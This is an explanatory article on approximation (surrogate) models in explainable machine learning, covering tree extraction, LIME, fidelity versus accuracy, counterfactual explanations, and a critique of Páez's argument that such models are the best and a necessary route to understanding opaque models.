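# Approximation Models and the Understanding of Opaque Machine-Learning Systems

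## What approximation models are and how they are built

An approximation model, also called a surrogate, proxy or interpretative model, is a simple model fitted to the behaviour of a complicated one so that people can study the simple model instead. The idea comes from machine learning, in which a computer program works out a rule from examples without a programmer writing it down. The trained model takes a description of a case, such as a loan application or a chest scan, and produces a prediction or a decision. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models, and many are too complicated for anyone to follow. A decision tree with a dozen yes-or-no questions is easy to follow. If the tree gives nearly the same answers as the complicated model, reading the tree seems to be a way to find out what that model does.

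Computer scientists have built approximation models since at least the mid-1990s, and philosophers took an interest later. In 2019, the philosopher Andrés Páez argued in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that approximation models are the best way to understand a machine-learning model that nobody can follow directly, and that they are necessary for interpreting its decisions after training. His argument depends on what understanding is, and especially on whether a partly false picture of something can help anyone understand it.

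### Opaque models and the ways around them

An opaque model, or "black box", is a trained model whose workings people cannot follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two reasons a model may be opaque: it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner keeps it secret. A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units, is too complicated. Its designers can inspect every number in it and still not know why it refused a particular loan. Secrecy can make even a short formula opaque, as when a company guards the formula for a credit score as a trade secret.

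Transparency is the opposite, meaning that a person can understand how the model itself works. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, splits it into three properties. A model is *simulatable* if a person could work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each part has a meaning that can be put into words, as when a branch of a decision tree stands for all patients with blood pressure above a certain level. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it will settle on a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three properties and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

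Lipton warns that trees and linear formulas are not always easier to understand than neural networks. A very deep tree, or a linear formula with thousands of terms, may be harder to take in than a compact neural network. Even a short formula can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

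Post hoc interpretability, unlike transparency, leaves the model's workings alone and tries to explain its decisions by means added after training, such as a picture of which parts of a scan mattered, a similar past case, or an approximation model. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this sense. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis although nobody can trace it through her neurons. In current usage, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe it in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, transparency typically assumes that one can see inside the model, while post hoc explanation may need only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs.

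An alternative to approximating an opaque model is to use an inherently interpretable one, which is simple enough for people to understand directly and makes the decisions itself. Rudin describes such models as constrained in form, such as by having very few terms or by obeying a rule that more debt never raises a credit score. She argues that people should use these models for high-stakes decisions, and that they usually lose little or no accuracy by doing so when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, take the more common view that the switch often reduces accuracy, so they keep the complex model and approximate it.

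An inherently interpretable tree and an approximation tree can look identical, but only the interpretable tree makes decisions, so its mistakes about applicants lead to wrong decisions. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes an approximation as a tree that only supplies explanations while the opaque model continues to classify the cases. If the approximation tree is wrong about the opaque model, the applicant's decision doesn't change, but the explanation of it is false.

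### Building a global approximation

Suppose a lender has trained an opaque model *f* on past loans and uses it to approve or refuse new applicants. A global approximation stands in for *f* over all its inputs. An analyst can build one using the applications on which the lender trained *f*, new applications, or ones she makes up. She runs each application through *f* and records the output. She then trains a small model *g* on the applications paired with these outputs, ignoring any data on who actually repaid. In the notation of *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021), the lender trained *f* on (X, y), meaning inputs and true outcomes, and the analyst trains *g* on (Xₛ, f(Xₛ)), where Xₛ may or may not be the same as X.

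Swapping the labels makes *g* an approximation of *f* rather than a second, cruder model of repayment, so a good *g* reproduces *f*'s mistakes.

The usual choice for *g* is a decision tree. The fitting algorithm starts with a single leaf, which gives everyone *f*'s most common answer, and then finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the applicants *f* approves from those it refuses. Bastani and his co-authors score the questions using Gini impurity, a standard measure of how mixed the answers in a group are, which equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each answer. Suppose *f* approves 50 of 100 applicants. The group's impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. The question "is income above 30,000?" divides them into two groups of 50, and *f* approves 45 in the richer group and 5 in the poorer one. Each group has an impurity of 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, so the question lowers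 the average impurity from 0.5 to 0.18. The algorithm chooses the question with the largest drop, then splits each of the two groups in the same way until the tree reaches the size the analyst has set.

When a tree learns from ordinary data, each question splits the cases into smaller groups, so the questions near the bottom are based on only a few cases. An approximation tree can avoid this problem because the analyst can always get more examples by running *f* on new inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, uses this approach in Trepan, a 1996 algorithm that many later methods follow. Before choosing a question deep in the tree, Trepan generates new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that point and runs *f* on each. In the paper's experiments, Trepan considered at least 1,000 cases, real and generated combined, before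 each choice.

Trepan also has a rule for where to grow the tree next:

priority of a point = (share of inputs that reach it) × (1 − agreement with *f* there)

A branch that 30% of inputs reach, and on which the tree already agrees with *f* 90% of the time, scores 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. A branch that only 5% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. So Trepan works on the first branch, although the tree agrees with *f* much less often on the second. This is sensible if the aim is the best overall match for a given size of tree, but it can leave a small group of unusual cases badly approximated for a long time, or permanently if the tree reaches its size limit first (15 questions in Craven and Shavlik's tests).

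An approximation fitted to impossible applicants would match *f* on inputs that don't occur in practice, so Bastani and his co-authors first fit a statistical distribution to the real training data and draw the made-up inputs from it. They used the method on a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features of a patient's record, and examined extracted trees of 31 nodes. Because the inputs are drawn at random, the extracted tree can vary between runs. When they ran the extraction ten times on the same forest, with 20,000 samples for each question, any two of the resulting trees had the same question at 67% of corresponding points on average, compared with 25% for an older method. Two analysts who approximate the same model can therefore get somewhat different trees.

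The other difficulty is size. In a toy example from Poyiadzi et al., a tree with seven leaves matched the opaque model on 92% of a grid of test points. A tree with more leaves would generally match more closely but be harder to read, and at some point the analyst could not follow the tree either.

### Building a local approximation

A local approximation imitates *f* only for inputs near one case, typically a single decision that somebody wants explained. A curved boundary looks nearly straight close up, so a very simple *g* may be good enough there even if it would be very inaccurate elsewhere.

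*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to query *f*, so it works regardless of how *f* is built. For example, a classifier might sort messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and put one message *x* under "Atheism".

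LIME begins by rewriting the message in terms a person can follow, as a list of ones and zeros that records which words are present. (For a photograph the entries would stand for patches of the image.) The classifier itself may work on something much less readable, and that does not matter. LIME then perturbs the message: it deletes words at random, a few in one copy and many in another, until it has perhaps 5,000 damaged copies. It runs every copy through *f* and records the probability of "Atheism" that comes out. Next it gives each copy *z* a weight according to its nearness to the original:

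πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a measure of distance and σ is a width that the analyst sets. A copy identical to the original has weight 1. The weight is about 0.37 at a distance of σ and about 0.02 at 2σ, so distant copies have little influence on the fit. Finally, LIME fits a linear model *g* to the weighted copies. This model gives each word a number of points for or against "Atheism", and LIME allows only a few words to have any points.

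Ribeiro and his co-authors put all this into one objective. The explanation of *f* at *x* is the model *g*, out of a family G of simple models, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term is the mismatch between *f* and *g* in the neighbourhood of *x*. For the linear version it is a weighted sum of squared errors over the perturbed copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

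where z′ is the ones-and-zeros form of the copy z. If *f* gives 0.9 for some copy and *g* gives 0.6, the squared error is 0.09. At a distance of σ that error adds about 0.033 to the sum, and at 2σ less than 0.002. The second term, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity. For a tree it could be the depth. In the linear version it is zero so long as *g* uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, which is a mathematician's way of imposing a hard limit. Finding the exact minimum under that limit takes too long, so in practice LIME first selects K words with a standard technique for sparse regression (the lasso) and then works out their points by ordinary least squares.

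In this example, a short list of words was enough to show that the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in its training data. The explanation for one message gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was 94% accurate on messages it had not seen, which would have satisfied most people.

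The analyst's choice of neighbourhood can change even the sign of a feature's weight. Poyiadzi and his co-authors fitted linear models around a single input to a neural network, using neighbourhoods of different sizes. The first of the two input features had a positive weight in the widest neighbourhood and a negative weight in the narrower ones. A reader would conclude from the widest fit that raising that feature increases the output, and from the others that it decreases it. Each fit describes *f* over its own region, so a local explanation is incomplete unless it states that region. A small region makes the fit more accurate, but an explanation that holds for only one applicant is of little use to the next. The LIME paper also acknowledges that if *f* bends sharply even close to *x*, there may be no faithful linear model.

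Two other methods for explaining single decisions are often discussed alongside LIME. One is SHAP, which divides the difference between *f*'s output for one case and its average output among the input features. It does this using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a team's winnings according to what each member contributes. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2018) presents SHAP as a remedy for the inconsistency of older importance scores.

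A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, for example "had your income been 4,000 higher, the lender would have approved you". One can search for such a change by querying *f*, without fitting any *g*.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the outputs of the approximation model match those of the opaque model. Accuracy is agreement with the truth. For yes-or-no decisions both are simple percentages:

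fidelity of *g* = share of cases in which *g* gives the same answer as *f*

accuracy of *g* = share of cases in which *g* gives the right answer

Researchers use "fidelity" and "accuracy" inconsistently. Craven and Shavlik define them as above, but Poyiadzi and his co-authors use both to mean the match with the opaque model. A reader who sees an accuracy of 92% therefore has to check what the approximation's predictions were compared with.

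The lender's model *f* decides correctly on 90 of 100 applicants, where a correct decision approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. An analyst fits a one-line rule *g*: approve if income is high. The rule agrees with *f* on 92 of the 100. The other eight are the only low-income applicants with a guarantor, somebody who has promised to pay if they cannot. The model approves all eight and the rule refuses them. Since each decision is either approve or refuse, exactly one of the two is right about each of these eight applicants. Suppose *f* is right about five and *g* is right about the other three.

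| Applicants | Number | *f* right | *g* right | *f* and *g* agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, with guarantor | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 92 | 85 | 85 | 92 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 88 | 92 |

The accuracy of *g* is 88% and its fidelity is 92%, but its fidelity is zero for low-income applicants with a guarantor, the people for whom an explanation would be most useful. Someone on a low income who reads the rule will conclude that she has no chance, when all she needed was a guarantor. Three of the eight approvals were mistakes, and nothing in *g* would lead the lender's auditors to look for them. Overall fidelity is an average over whatever cases the analyst happened to test, so it can hide a complete failure in a small group.

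A rule's accuracy can also be higher than its fidelity. Another rule might be right about 90 applicants, exactly as many as *f*, but make its ten mistakes on ten different people. It would then disagree with *f* on 20 applicants, so its fidelity would be only 80%. It would predict repayment as well as *f* does, but it would match *f* less closely than the crude income rule.

Real data show the same thing in a milder form. Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy and agreement with the network on four data sets. On heart disease, the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly and the Trepan tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. On a task of recognising promoters, which are stretches of DNA that switch genes on, the tree matched the correct answer more often (87.6%) than it matched the network (85.7%). In all four cases the extracted tree was also more accurate than conventional trees trained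 directly on the data, though on the promoters the difference was not statistically significant. This higher accuracy is a good reason to extract a tree for prediction, but it is little evidence of whether the tree describes the network well.

High fidelity also doesn't show that *g* uses the same features as *f*, because fidelity compares only outputs. If nearly all high-income applicants live in the same few districts, a rule based on address will match *f* about as well as a rule based on income, even if *f* has no access to addresses. Rudin points out that an approximation can reproduce a model's predictions almost perfectly while using completely different features. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure what *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) calls internal fidelity. They compute how much each feature contributes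 to the output of *f* and of *g*, with SHAP for example, and compare the two sets of contributions. This catches some mismatches, but the contributions only summarize what the models do, and the underlying calculations may still differ.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

Whether any of these models helps people understand *f* depends on what understanding is. Páez takes his distinctions on this question from epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge) and psychology.

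*Understanding-why* is understanding why a particular thing is so, such as why the lender refused this applicant. It takes more than memorizing a fact. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth, and could not say what would happen if emissions stopped, knows why the earth is warming but does not yet understand why.

*Objectual understanding* is understanding a whole system or body of knowledge by grasping how its parts depend on one another. Someone with this understanding of the lender's model could say how income, debts and guarantors together affect its output across all applicants.

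*Functional understanding* is understanding a thing by its purpose and by what it does with its inputs, without knowing its mechanism. For example, the owner of an alarm clock can understand that it rings because she set it to wake her, even if she knows nothing about the circuit that closes when it rings.

*Factivity* is the requirement that an explanation, or anything else that gives understanding, be true. If a man believes that vandals burned down his house, but faulty wiring caused the fire, then on a factive view he does not understand why it burned down, however coherent his account is. The rule "approve if income is high" is false of the lender's model, and any approximation simpler than the original model is likely to be false of it in some cases.

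## The argument that approximation models are the best and a necessary route

Páez begins with truth. Philosophers of science have traditionally required an explanation to be true, and he thinks nobody can find true explanations of an opaque model's decisions. He concludes that researchers should aim for understanding instead, and that approximation models are the way to get it. In order, his reasoning comes to this:

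1. An explanation, in the traditional sense, must be true.
2. An opaque model's complexity, and the randomness in its training, put true explanations of its decisions out of reach.
3. Understanding need not rest wholly on truths, so people can understand an opaque model that nobody can explain.
4. To understand a single decision is to have objectual understanding of the model around that decision, because someone who understands the decision can say what would have happened had things been different.
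5. Functional understanding of the model is not enough.
6. Approximation models give people objectual understanding of the opaque model, and no other method does.
7. Therefore approximation models are the best way to understand an opaque model, and nobody can interpret its decisions after training without one.

Páez argues for the first five steps but supports only part of the sixth. He says that approximation models provide objectual understanding and that current methods for explaining single decisions provide only functional understanding. He does not show that no other method could do better, which the argument needs in order to conclude that approximation models are necessary.

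He uses familiar objects to argue that understanding does not require full truth. A subway map distorts distances and misplaces tunnels, but passengers can find their way with it because it has the right lines, stations and intersections. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can show someone why a planet sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky, even if she cannot put the reason into words. Epistemologists dispute how much falsehood is compatible with understanding, but few would deny that such models help.

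Páez has two further reasons for moving from explanation to understanding. One is that different people need different things from the same model. A parole officer who uses a risk score will never have a computer scientist's expertise and should not be expected to. The other is that no explanation can guarantee trust. Páez treats trust as a decision to accept an output and act on it, and two people with the same information may decide differently because one has more to lose.

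### Three conditions on a good approximation

Páez considers an approximation model good if it matches the opaque model closely and reliably enough, comes with sufficient information about its limits, and makes sense to its intended users. He takes the second condition from Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), who argue in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is accurate, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain.

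On its own, the lender's one-line rule misleads the eight low-income applicants with a guarantor. Adding a note that the rule does not apply to such applicants makes it match the model for everyone it still covers. But an analyst can write that note only if she has already found those eight, and Mittelstadt and his co-authors complained in 2019 that researchers generally avoided the testing needed to find such cases.

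There is a trade-off between fit and comprehensibility, and Páez sets no threshold for either. The right balance depends on the users' background, their expertise and the time they have. He points out that none of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with real experiments on how long people need to understand an approximation.

### Whether opacity puts the truth out of reach

Páez says that even someone who examined a network's training data and all its weights could not trace the network's successes and failures to particular causal paths inside it. He attributes this to complexity and chance, because the procedures that train a network select data and adjust weights partly at random.

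Chance is the weaker of these obstacles. It affects which network training produces. A lender who trains twice on the same data may get two networks that disagree about some applicants, and there may be no better explanation than luck for why she got one and not the other. But once training ends, the weights are fixed, and the same application normally produces the same output every time. Some systems also use chance when they run, as when a language model randomly samples its next word, but even then the weights and the input determine the probabilities.

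Anyone who has a network's file can read any number in it, change it and see what happens. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, discusses Centaur, a large network that imitates human behaviour in psychology experiments. Researchers can observe and manipulate each of its connections, which should make it easier to study than an animal. The article also warns that nobody has an independent, correct account of how such a network works, so it can be hard to tell whether the tools for studying it give real insight.

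That leaves complexity, and Páez seems to have come to favor this explanation. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, a later paper on very simple approximation models, he attributes the impossibility of a true description to the complexity of the mathematical operations.

Complexity rules out only a complete account that a person could take in. A record of every multiplication behind a refusal would be true but useless. As Mittelstadt and colleagues observe, the same goes for a particle-by-particle description of any physical system, yet people still give true explanations of fires and floods by picking out one or two causes. "The model refused you because you had no guarantor" is an explanation of this kind. If the model would have approved the same applicant with a guarantor, the lack of one was a *difference-maker*, a factor whose change would have changed the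 outcome. An analyst can check this with a single query.

So the premise is probably right about full accounts of a network's inner workings, at least for now, and wrong about partial truths concerning what made a difference. Some philosophers are more hopeful even about inner workings. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, grant that artificial neural networks are hard to understand, but deny that using them in neuroscience forces a fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding.

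### From one decision to the whole model

Páez uses the case of global warming to argue that understanding a model's decision requires some understanding of the model. To say how an eruption on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883 would affect temperatures, a person needs to know something about the structure and chemistry of the atmosphere, which is objectual understanding of a larger subject. Following the philosopher Stephen Grimm, Páez infers that understanding-why is just objectual understanding on a local scale. Similarly, to understand why the lender refused one applicant, a person has to know something about how the model treats applicants.

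Philosophers often separate explanatory understanding from objectual understanding. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* lists them as two kinds, each with its own literature. The usual reason for separating them is that understanding why something happened seems to require truth. A man who wrongly blames vandals for his house fire, for example, does not understand why the house burned. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. The theory is strictly false, yet it would be odd to say that she cannot understand why the bridge fell.

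Suppose Páez is right to merge them. He concludes that understanding a decision takes "some degree" of objectual understanding, so his argument depends on how much is required. An applicant who has learned that either a guarantor or another 4,000 of income would have changed her result knows a little about how the parts of the model depend on one another, and she could have learned it from a few queries. If that is enough, she didn't need an approximation model. If it isn't, Páez needs an argument for a higher standard. The climate example doesn't provide one, because nobody can observe the effect of an eruption that did not happen, and theory is the only way to work it out.

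### Changing inputs and watching outputs

Some methods let a user alter an input and see how the decision changes. Páez denies that this is "genuine counterfactual reasoning", which he says draws on knowledge of how the model works. He argues that users who tinker with inputs can form only generalizations with a very weak inductive base.

This seems mistaken for a single what-if question. To find out whether the lender would have approved her with a guarantor, the applicant (or someone with access to the model) can submit that application and read the result. This requires no induction, and the answer is more reliable than one from an approximation tree, which may be wrong about the model.

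The weak base matters when users generalize from cases they have tried to cases they haven't. How weak it is depends on the number of possible inputs. With five yes-or-no features there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible applicants, and a user could try them all. With 30 features there are 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, and 10,000 queries would cover roughly one in 107,000. A user who generalizes from those 10,000 queries takes the same risk as an analyst who fits a tree to them. The analyst's algorithm may be better at choosing queries and summarizing the results, but it has no other source of information about the model.

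Páez's remark also fits badly with an earlier part of his paper, where he calls tinkering an obvious source of causal knowledge. He says that someone who adjusts a lever or an input variable and watches the effects is beginning to understand the system, and that her ability to steer it into new states is a sign of that understanding.

A more charitable reading emphasizes the word "reasoning". A pupil who does all her sums on a calculator gets the right answers but may not be able to tell whether an answer is plausible. Similarly, a user who has to query the model for every question learns what it would do but can't work any of it out herself. To reason about a new case, she needs a compact mental picture of the model. A decision tree gives her a ready-made one, though it is occasionally wrong. On this reading, Páez is right that queries alone don't amount to understanding, but a user might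 still form her own picture after enough of them.

### Functional and mechanistic understanding

The contrast between functional and mechanistic understanding comes from psychology, and Páez takes it from *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, by Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld. One of their examples is a fawn with white spots. The spots can be explained mechanistically, by the genes and prenatal environment that produced them, or functionally, by how they hide the fawn from predators on sun-flecked ground.

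"Functional" in this sense is about purpose. A functional explanation of a loan decision would be "the model refused her in order to avoid a loan that she wouldn't repay". Páez stretches the word to cover methods that merely relate inputs to outputs, such as LIME, whose list of words and weights contains nothing about purpose, so it is unclear whether the psychological findings he relies on apply to these methods. In one experiment, by Lombrozo and Gwynne, people read about an invented plant, the narp, whose speckles come from a particular gene and attract the butterflies that pollinate it. People who explained the speckles by their role in attracting butterflies were more likely than others to extend further facts about the speckles to a different plant that also attracts butterflies. Páez infers that functional understanding of a model will make users readily conclude that similar inputs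 produce similar decisions. But the two plants shared a function, which is different from being similar inputs to a model.

Páez also draws a stronger distinction than Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld do. They argue firmly only that functional and mechanistic understanding have different *objects*. They say the two also differ in content, in role and in how they feel, but they don't think these differences make them different kinds of understanding, just as statistics and geometry don't require different kinds of knowledge. Páez cites the same three differences and concludes that functional understanding is "a different kind of understanding altogether".

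Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld offer two arguments, which they call tentative, that functional and mechanistic understanding differ in kind. The first, which Páez also mentions, is that functions imply standards. An alarm clock can perform its function badly, but a bare causal process has no function to perform. The second is that functional understanding can rest on an account of how a thing might possibly work, while mechanistic understanding seems to require an account of how it actually works.

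His practical objections to functional understanding don't depend on the psychology. He grants that people can follow book or film recommendations without looking for mechanisms. For weightier decisions, his first worry is that the world may stop resembling the training data. Suppose the lender's model has learned to rate applicants from one district as good risks because a large factory there pays good wages, and then the factory closes. Users couldn't tell from the model's past accuracy that this pattern no longer holds. Páez concludes that users need at least a local objectual understanding to judge whether a model has learned patterns that will last.

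He is right that past accuracy is not enough. Yet LIME, which he counts as functional, exposed this kind of fault in the classifier that relied on header words such as "Posting". A tree that revealed the lender's reliance on the district would still not show whether the pattern will last, because that depends on the factory. Sullivan (2022) makes a similar argument about science in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She holds that being a black box does not limit the understanding a model can give of the world. As Páez summarizes her view, that understanding depends on the evidence that links the model to its subject.

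Páez also worries that functional methods will drift towards what users like and expect, and so oversimplify. The same pressure acts on approximation models, as he admits in his conclusion when he says they can provide "false assurances of comprehensibility".

The remaining objection, a legal one, is that when a model harms someone, nobody can assign guilt on the basis of past accuracy, so investigators have to find out why the model produced that result. But investigators can learn far more than past accuracy by varying the inputs. To see whether an applicant's sex affected a refusal, they can change that entry alone and run the model again. This test will miss a model that discriminates through postcodes, so they would have to vary those too. An approximation tree could mislead them more seriously, because it might match nearly every decision while using postcode in place of sex. Mittelstadt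 et al. mention this danger for explanations after the fact in general, which can attribute a decision to an acceptable feature that stands in for a protected one.

### The tree does not open the model either

Páez classes LIME as functional because it perturbs inputs "without worrying about the actual computation". He complains that many methods for explaining single decisions "do not even attempt to open the black box". Neither Trepan nor the method Bastani and his co-authors used to build their diabetes trees attempts this. If leaving the black box closed makes a method functional, then these global trees are functional too, and Páez's complaint about trusting a model like an oracle applies to people who rely on the trees.

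Páez might answer that the standard is whether a method fits a simple model that people can study. But LIME does this too, though its model is only local. Mittelstadt and his co-authors list LIME among methods that approximate a complex model with a simpler one, and Páez follows their paper when he names linear approximations and decision trees as the most common types. By this standard, LIME provides local objectual understanding, which is all he requires for understanding a decision. So neither standard separates global trees from LIME.

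The test that Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld suggest, "how possibly" against "how actually", doesn't help the argument for approximation models. A tree fitted to a model's outputs describes one procedure that *could* produce nearly the same decisions, so the understanding it gives is functional. A reader may easily miss this, because a tree looks like a mechanism. People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way devices such as flush toilets work, and Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld report the suggestion that they mistake a grasp of what a device is for, or how to operate it, for a grasp of its mechanism. Someone who has read an approximation tree could make the same mistake about the opaque model.

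Páez's later paper offers material for a reply. He accepts that approximation models show what the opaque model computes but not the steps or machinery by which it does so. Unlike local methods, which he says leave the user with piecemeal correlations, they supply general rules connecting the features, a "functional scaffolding" for what-if reasoning. A user can follow one branch of a decision tree, then another, and compare the results. Objectual understanding, he says, requires her to grasp how combinations of inputs influence the output and to be able to connect those inputs and outputs with things she recognizes in the world. People can test whether she has this understanding by seeing whether she can, for example, predict the model's behavior, fix it or game it.

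This reply preserves the argument but changes it. In 2019 Páez equated a mechanistic understanding of a decision with a local objectual understanding of the model. A tree fitted to outputs carries no information about the mechanism, so if such a tree can provide objectual understanding, he has to give up that equation. The tree then differs from a LIME explanation in how much of the model it covers and how well it connects the features. This is a real advantage, but one of degree, and Páez concedes in a footnote that developers can combine many local results into a hypothesis about the model's main features.

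He could instead require approximations to imitate the internals of the opaque model, as replacement models do by reproducing a neural network's internal computation with more readable components. That would restore a sharp distinction between functional and mechanistic methods, but most of the approximation models he discusses would then count as functional and fail the requirement.

### Whether they are the best route

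Whether approximation models are the best route depends on the alternatives and on who is choosing. Páez considers only models whose designers built them as black boxes. He does not compare approximating such a model to replacing it with an inherently interpretable one, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. He also says at the outset that no single strategy is likely to succeed equally in all cases, which softens the claim.

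The later paper softens the claim further, calling very simple approximation models "perhaps the best epistemic tool available" for a wide variety of people. Páez uses the diabetes model as his example. Its developers want to find faults and improve performance, a doctor wants to give sound advice, a patient wants to know which habits to change, and an auditor wants to know whether the model relies on anything unlawful. He thinks a small tree can help all of them. From it, a patient can learn, for instance, that lower cholesterol combined with less tobacco makes a large difference to whether the model labels her high-risk. Whether the combination affects her health is a causal question, and he acknowledges that approximation models don't supply causal information. He also calls them "clearly inadequate" for developers who want to intervene in the algorithm itself.

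Much of his evidence against local methods concerns their instability, since the explanation may change when the random sampling is repeated. The repeated extractions from the diabetes forest showed that extracted trees have the same weakness. This leaves a plausible claim about users who want a rough view of the whole model and can tolerate some errors, but only experiments with such users can show whether it holds.

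### Whether they are necessary

Necessity is a much stronger claim. A single way of understanding a decision without an approximation model would refute it, and counterfactual explanations look like one. Mittelstadt and his co-authors describe a method, due to Wachter and themselves, that searches for an altered case *c* close to the original case *x* for which the opaque model *f* gives a target output T. The search tries to make this sum small:

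λ · (f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

The first term penalizes a case that misses the target, and the second penalizes distance from the original. The number λ sets how much the target matters, and the search raises λ to force *c* towards the target. Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.40 and approves people at 0.50, so T is 0.50. Suppose also that each extra 1,000 of income counts as a distance of 1.

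| Altered case | Score | Distance | Sum at λ = 100 | Sum at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Income 2,000 higher | 0.45 | 2 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| Income 4,000 higher | 0.50 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

At λ = 100, the best of the three cases is the one with no changes, which doesn't help the applicant. At λ = 1,000, the best is the case with 4,000 more income, which the model approves. This procedure never fits a simpler model *g*. The resulting statement, "with 4,000 more income, the lender would have approved you", is true of *f* itself, so there is no approximation whose fit needs checking.

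Páez has several possible answers. In a footnote he distinguishes asking why the model made this decision and not another, which requires facts, from asking what change would have led to the other decision. He thinks the answer to the second question is a hypothetical statement, not an explanation. The distinction doesn't help here, because his own standard for interpreting a decision is understanding. His later criticisms of counterfactuals are more substantial. The result depends on how the analyst measures distance, and there is no principled way to choose a measure. Small changes to the input can lead to very different counterfactuals. The search may also recommend something the applicant can't do, because it ignores causes in the world. Mittelstadt and his co-authors add that one altered case is of little use if it isn't relevant to what the person wants to know.

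These are good reasons to give the applicant several counterfactuals and check that they are feasible, but they do not show that she needs an approximation model. Páez can still say that she lacks the objectual understanding to properly use what she has learned, but then the whole case for necessity depends on how much objectual understanding a single decision requires, which he leaves vague.

Explanations by example are a weaker counterexample. Caruana and his colleagues proposed in 1999 that a medical model should report the training cases it treats as most similar to the patient, since doctors often justify a treatment by citing earlier cases. This needs no approximation either, and Páez himself lists examples among the routes to understanding. A student learns the rules of logic from textbook examples and gradually stops needing the examples. But an example doesn't show which of its features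 matter. If a lender refuses an applicant and shows her three similar people it also refused, all with low incomes and all from her district, she cannot tell whether income or address counted against them. Páez notes in the later paper that non-experts find such methods easier to follow but are prone to misread them.

With access to the weights, a researcher can also intervene inside the network. She might set one internal unit to the value it has for an otherwise identical applicant with a guarantor, and change nothing else. If the refusal becomes an approval, she has learned something true about the mechanism behind that decision that she could not have learned from a tree fitted to outputs. By Páez's 2019 standard, this comes closer to understanding than most approximation models do. The method doesn't help people outside the company, who can't access the weights, and the unit may not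 correspond to anything a person would recognize. The Transmitter's caution about whether such tools give real insight also applies here. Still, if the method works even sometimes, approximation models are not a necessary route to understanding.

The claim is nearly true if understanding a model means being able to answer many what-if questions without consulting it, and if a simplified mental picture counts as an approximation. Anyone who understands a model in this sense must have such a picture. But they could have formed it from a tree, from a few dozen counterfactuals, or by working with the model for a year, so on this reading the claim gives analysts no particular reason to fit a tree for them.

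### The likeness to scientific models

Páez agrees with Mittelstadt and his co-authors that approximation models resemble scientific models, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Mittelstadt's group treats the resemblance as a warning. Engineers know that Newtonian physics is good enough for much everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, whereas a person who receives an approximation of a credit model usually doesn't know where it fails.

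They borrow a classification from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted the properties of a scientific model into those known to match its subject, those known not to match, and those nobody has checked. The lender's one-line rule has all three kinds. It correctly includes income, it is wrong about people with guarantors, and perhaps nobody has checked how well it works for the self-employed. An applicant who receives only the rule can't tell which properties are which.

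Another problem with linear approximations such as LIME's is that they give each feature one weight, and no choice of weights can represent how some beliefs depend on each other. Mittelstadt and his co-authors illustrate this with an example from the computer scientist Tim Miller. Someone believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If she hears that it has three wings, she will probably still think it is a bee, one that has lost a wing. If she hears that it has two, she may decide it is a fly. She will call it a spider only if it has eight legs *and* no wings.

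They also think that approximation models poorly match what people want from an explanation. Drawing on Miller's review of research in psychology and philosophy, they say that people ask why one thing happened *instead of another*, expect to hear one or two causes, and go back and forth with whoever is explaining. They therefore want researchers to work more on contrastive explanations and on dialogue that lets people challenge a decision.

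Páez writes that his view is "exactly the opposite". He argues that the philosophers' notion of explanation doesn't apply to opaque models, and he is unwilling to call something an explanation merely because it satisfies the person who hears it. Scientific models offer indirect but objective understanding, so he sees approximation models' resemblance to them as an advantage.

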